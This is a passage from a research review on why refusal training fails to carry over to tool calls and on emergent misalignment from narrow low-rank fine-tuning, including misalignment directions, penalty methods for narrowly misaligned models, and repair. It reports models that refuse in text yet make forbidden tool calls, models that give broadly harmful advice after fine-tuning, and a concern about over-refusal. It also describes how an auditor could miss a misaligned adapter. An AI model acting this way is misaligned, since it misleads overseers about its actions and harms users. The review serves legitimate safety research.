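A model with access to tools writes text and also calls, which are structured commands for other software to carry out, such as to send a message or delete a file. Refusal training in chat makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal, but it may do little to prevent harmful calls if the training set contains no calls.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a request in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This still happened 219 times across the six models when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) stressed safety. A test that looked only for refusal phrases would have counted these responses as safe. Rules enforced by outside software reduced information leaks but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

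*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat and tool use on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safe its tool calls were. In the worst case, a model made unsafe calls for 66% of the requests it refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action than when it was replying in chat, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call.

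This resembles the drop in Ax from 3 to 0.2, but restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models. It did so mostly by removing the call instead of replacing it with a safe one. If refusal adapters behave similarly, increasing their strength during tool use won't be enough. Training examples that pair harmful requests for tool use with safe actions would address the problem more directly.

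Neither study trained refusal adapters, and no published experiment seems to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same chat refusals and then test both on tool use. Researchers could tune the learning rate separately for each method, then choose one checkpoint from each so that the two refuse harmful requests at the same rate in English chat, and harmless requests at the same rate too. Testing both checkpoints with tools and in languages absent from training would show whether low rank affects how far refusal carries over. Without this matching, a gap might only mean that one method had produced stronger refusal in English chat.

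## Why narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Refusal training can fail because the refusals don't generalise enough. When a model is trained on harmful examples, however, bad answers learned in one field can spread to many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Low-rank adapters produce this effect easily, and experiments on it are the best evidence so far of how widely a small adapter can change a model's behaviour.

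### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The effect therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as its flaws.

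Models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers, so Turner, Soligo and colleagues used language models to write three cleaner datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that human writing can also make models broadly misaligned. They trained models on the lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The highest-voted answers to the same questions had a smaller effect, so part of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

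A single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause this broad change in behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it on Qwen2.5-14B with the financial data. They set α to 256, which at rank 1 multiplies the product BA by 256, so the update can be large even though its rank is the lowest possible.

### Counting misaligned answers

Most studies follow Betley and colleagues' scoring rule, in which a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes answers that may just be nonsense. The alignment threshold also excludes some poor answers, such as a coherent one that scores 35 for alignment.

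The usual test has only eight questions, which Betley and colleagues chose because they brought out interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the misalignment rate was 20% on these eight but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Some studies divide the number of misaligned answers by all answers, while others divide by only the coherent ones. If 12 of 100 answers are misaligned and another 40 are incoherent, the first method gives 12% and the second gives 20%.

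A single rate also doesn't show what kind of harm a model does. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight open models, using 13 training sets. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could behave very differently. They also left out test questions on the subject of the training data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained to do so has only learned its task.

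Rao and colleagues also ran a refusal test, StrongREJECT, and saw no strong change. Their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but handled harmful requests much as before. A developer who tested only refusal could miss emergent misalignment.

### A shared direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for something that misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B had in common. For each of the model's 48 layers, they computed a mean-difference direction by subtracting the average residual stream over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. When they added one of these directions to the original chat model at a single middle layer, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned.

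They then removed the directions from misaligned models. If r is a direction of length 1 and x is the residual stream, removal gives

$$x' = x-(r\cdot x)\,r$$

so x keeps everything except its component along r. The first model they tested had nine rank-1 adapters trained on bad medical advice, the same kind of model whose read directions they had probed, and 11.25% of its answers were misaligned. Removing each layer's own direction lowered this to 0%, and using one direction for the whole model lowered it to 1%.

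A direction from the medical model also cut the rate in a model trained on sports advice, from 20.2% to 4.5%. The sports model had rank-32 adapters on 336 matrices, so the two models differed in their adapters as well as their data. This transfer is good evidence that both kinds of training used something already present in the chat model.

#### A write vector that points elsewhere

The write vector B of a rank-1 adapter that causes misalignment had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the mean-difference direction for misalignment at the same layer. The similarity should be much higher if misalignment has a direction in the residual stream and the adapter writes along it. Two random directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.014, so the match was better than chance but very small.

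The effects of the two vectors were much more alike. When the researchers added each vector to the chat model, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above that of random vectors. Later layers are non-linear, so they can turn different inputs into similar outputs.

The small overlap also seems to matter more than its size suggests. At a similarity of 0.04, the shared part makes up less than 0.2% of B's squared length, yet removing it from B lowered misalignment by 30%. Removing the same direction from the residual stream at that layer lowered it by 76%. Most likely, B produces the behaviour partly through this small shared part and partly in other ways. An auditor who compared an adapter's write vector with a known misalignment direction would find almost no match and might wrongly clear the adapter.

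#### Where the direction fails to transfer

The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of requests for advice answered with bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried more varied data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial training had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

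The format of the training data accounts for some of this. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code-completion tasks with the same content. In a Qwen model, the direction from the code version had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Moving a dataset from advice to code weakened its effect every time, by about half on average.

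Removing a direction taken from a model trained on different data can make misalignment worse. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. It is unclear why. The second direction may carry something that suppresses bad answers, or removing it may simply disturb the model. Testing the removal of a few random directions would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a developer can't extract one misalignment direction and rely on it as a filter for every kind of training data.

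### Training a model to be bad only at medicine

The existence of a shared direction doesn't explain why training uses it, since a model could instead learn only to give bad medical advice. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update by the same team, describes an attempt to train such a model and compare it with the usual, broadly misaligned kind.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made the model give bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. The model still became broadly misaligned when five-sixths of the data was good advice on other subjects. General misalignment fell to 0% with about twelve good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

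What worked was a penalty on any change outside medicine:

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

L_medical is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice. D_KL is the KL divergence between the answers of the original and trained models on other subjects, and λ sets its weight. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a similar question in another field, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. The two sets therefore differed mainly in subject.

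With a large λ, the trained model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The method worked for a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and a steering vector, all at layer 24.

With a smaller λ, some models also scored 0% on the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained update. These models had learned the general behaviour, but too weakly for it to show at the normal scale. Testing an adjustable adapter only at its normal setting would miss this.

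The researchers also produced narrow models by training for many passes on very few examples, about four for a rank-1 adapter. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

#### Efficiency and stability

The researchers multiplied the trained update for each solution by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one with a smaller update, so they call it more efficient.

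For stability, they mixed noise into the trained numbers:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$$

Here x is the trained vector or matrix, and y is noise at right angles to it. If both have the same length, so does the mixture. At ε = 0.6, for example, the mixture is 0.8x + 0.6y. In all three setups, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level.

Narrowly misaligned models drifted back to general misalignment when training continued without the penalty. This is unsurprising given the earlier results, since a lower loss was available and the penalty no longer kept training away from it. Conversely, adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow.

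Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions without a penalty by varying the learning-rate schedule when training Qwen2.5-32B on the financial data. No run was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They tested only one dataset this way, but the result fits the idea that ordinary training rarely finds a narrow solution by chance.

### Why the broad solution fits better

Oddly, a model that is bad at everything fits bad medical advice better than one that is bad only at medicine. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has a higher loss because it makes mistakes in recognising medical questions. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer, so a few very low probabilities raise the average loss a lot.

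Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose the narrow model gives bad answers a probability of 0.7 on the 90% of medical questions that it recognises and 0.01 on the rest. Its average probability is higher, at 0.63, but its average loss is 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.78, which is worse.

A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so they should rarely make this mistake. The objection is reasonable, and the researcher presented the idea as a possibility the team had not yet tested.

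A small example suggests why the general solution might also be smaller. Suppose three numbers record whether an input asks for advice, concerns medicine and concerns money. Medical questions are then (1, 1, 0) and financial ones are (1, 0, 1). A rank-1 adapter with the read direction (1, 1, 0) computes 2 on medical questions and 1 on financial ones, so it gives bad financial advice at half strength. An adapter with the read direction (0, 2, 0) also computes 2 on medical questions but 0 on financial ones, and its read direction is longer (2, compared with about 1.4).

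Both fit the medical data equally well, but the first has length 1.41 and the second has length 2. Training would also tend to find the first, because each step moves A along the training inputs, which here are all (1, 1, 0). Only examples from outside medicine would push down the first number in A.

### Rank and range

In these experiments, the narrow and general adapters had the same rank, were in the same layer and were both trained on bad medical advice, so the difference in how broadly they changed behaviour came from the penalty. Low rank limits how many directions an adapter can use in each matrix, but not the range of situations in which it acts. Most inputs have something in common with the training data, so Ax is seldom exactly zero.

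Low rank doesn't prevent narrow behaviour either. A steering vector has no read direction, yet the penalty confined its effect to medicine. The frozen layers must have determined when the vector had an effect, as they did for the backdoor that Wang, Engels and colleagues built from a single vector.

Training a refusal adapter at rank 1 therefore won't limit refusals to the kinds of request in the training set. To stop the model refusing harmless requests, the developer still needs to include harmless examples in training or penalise changes to the model's answers.

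#### Predicting how far the behaviour spreads

If an adapter acts on whatever resembles its training data, harmful training should affect similar prompts more than dissimilar ones, and Li and colleagues found that it did. They collected 822 real user prompts that could be answered harmfully. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt's activations in each model were from the average for the training prompts. After training, prompts closer to that average got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

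That figure probably overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 before computing it, and they report the result from the layer that worked best. In the three advice datasets, prompts that left more freedom in how to answer were also closer to the training data, so freedom rather than distance might explain part of the result. That freedom doesn't explain the result for insecure code.

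The uneven spread is also relevant to a popular explanation, that harmful training switches the model to a villainous persona. Wang and colleagues found SAE features for such a persona that could be used to increase or reduce misalignment. But when Li and colleagues simply instructed models to be evil, harmfulness was not consistently related to distance, with correlations from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. A persona may still be part of what a model learns from harmful data, but the training data affect where it appears.

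### Larger models, early stopping and repair

Most of this work used models with 14 to 32 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, using rank-32 adapters for the open ones. They had each model complete neutral sentences and scored the completions from 0 to 10. They compared training on insecure code with training on secure code to control for the general damage that any fine-tuning does.

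GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B did so with both random seeds, and three others did with one. Bad medical advice affected all 12 models. Larger models were more affected by both kinds of data, and the correlation with size was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medicine. The effect is therefore not limited to small models. However, some of the medical result may be ordinary learning, because the test included questions about human safety and welfare.

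Models trained on insecure code usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept 93% of the coding skill on average. For models trained on medical advice, no safe checkpoint kept 90% of the skill. The title's claim that these models are overtrained therefore fits the code results better than the medical ones.

Changing the text in a model's original training looks like a weaker remedy. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether this text could protect a model. All four of its models, including one that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI, became misaligned on each of three harmful datasets.

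When Rao and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on safe financial advice, it apparently responded to the length of the answers as well as their content. About 40 safe examples were enough to restore the model, and further harmful training then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the restored model again.

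### When good conduct spreads

The effects of narrow training on good answers can spread too. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. They trained it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. For each narrow model, the safety examples were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts.

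The researchers also removed all examples about weapons from the harassment set and all examples about misinformation from the illegal-acts set, so that they could test each model on the category missing from its training data. A larger model had written the safe answers by revising harmful ones according to one of four ethical codes. The two sets and four codes gave eight narrow models.

Every narrow model was much safer than the original, both overall and on the category missing from its training. Even the worst had a harmful-answer rate about 56 percentage points lower. Models trained on all categories were even safer. This is some of the clearest evidence that refusal can carry over to new kinds of harm, although it comes from one fairly small model.

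A second test suggests that more than caution carried over from the narrow training. The HarmBench results alone could mean that the models had only learned to refuse anything alarming. The researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks. Models trained on consequentialist answers about harassment or crime agreed more with consequentialist statements than with rule-based ones, and models trained on rule-based answers did the opposite. The ethical code of deferring to humans carried over less clearly.

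Neither test measured how often the narrow models refused harmless requests. If broad refusal is also the easier solution for training to find, a few hundred examples may protect against many kinds of harm but also increase over-refusal. Running the eight models on XSTest would show by how much. A developer could then retrain them with the penalty that confined bad advice to medicine, this time computing it on harmless requests, and check whether the protection remains.
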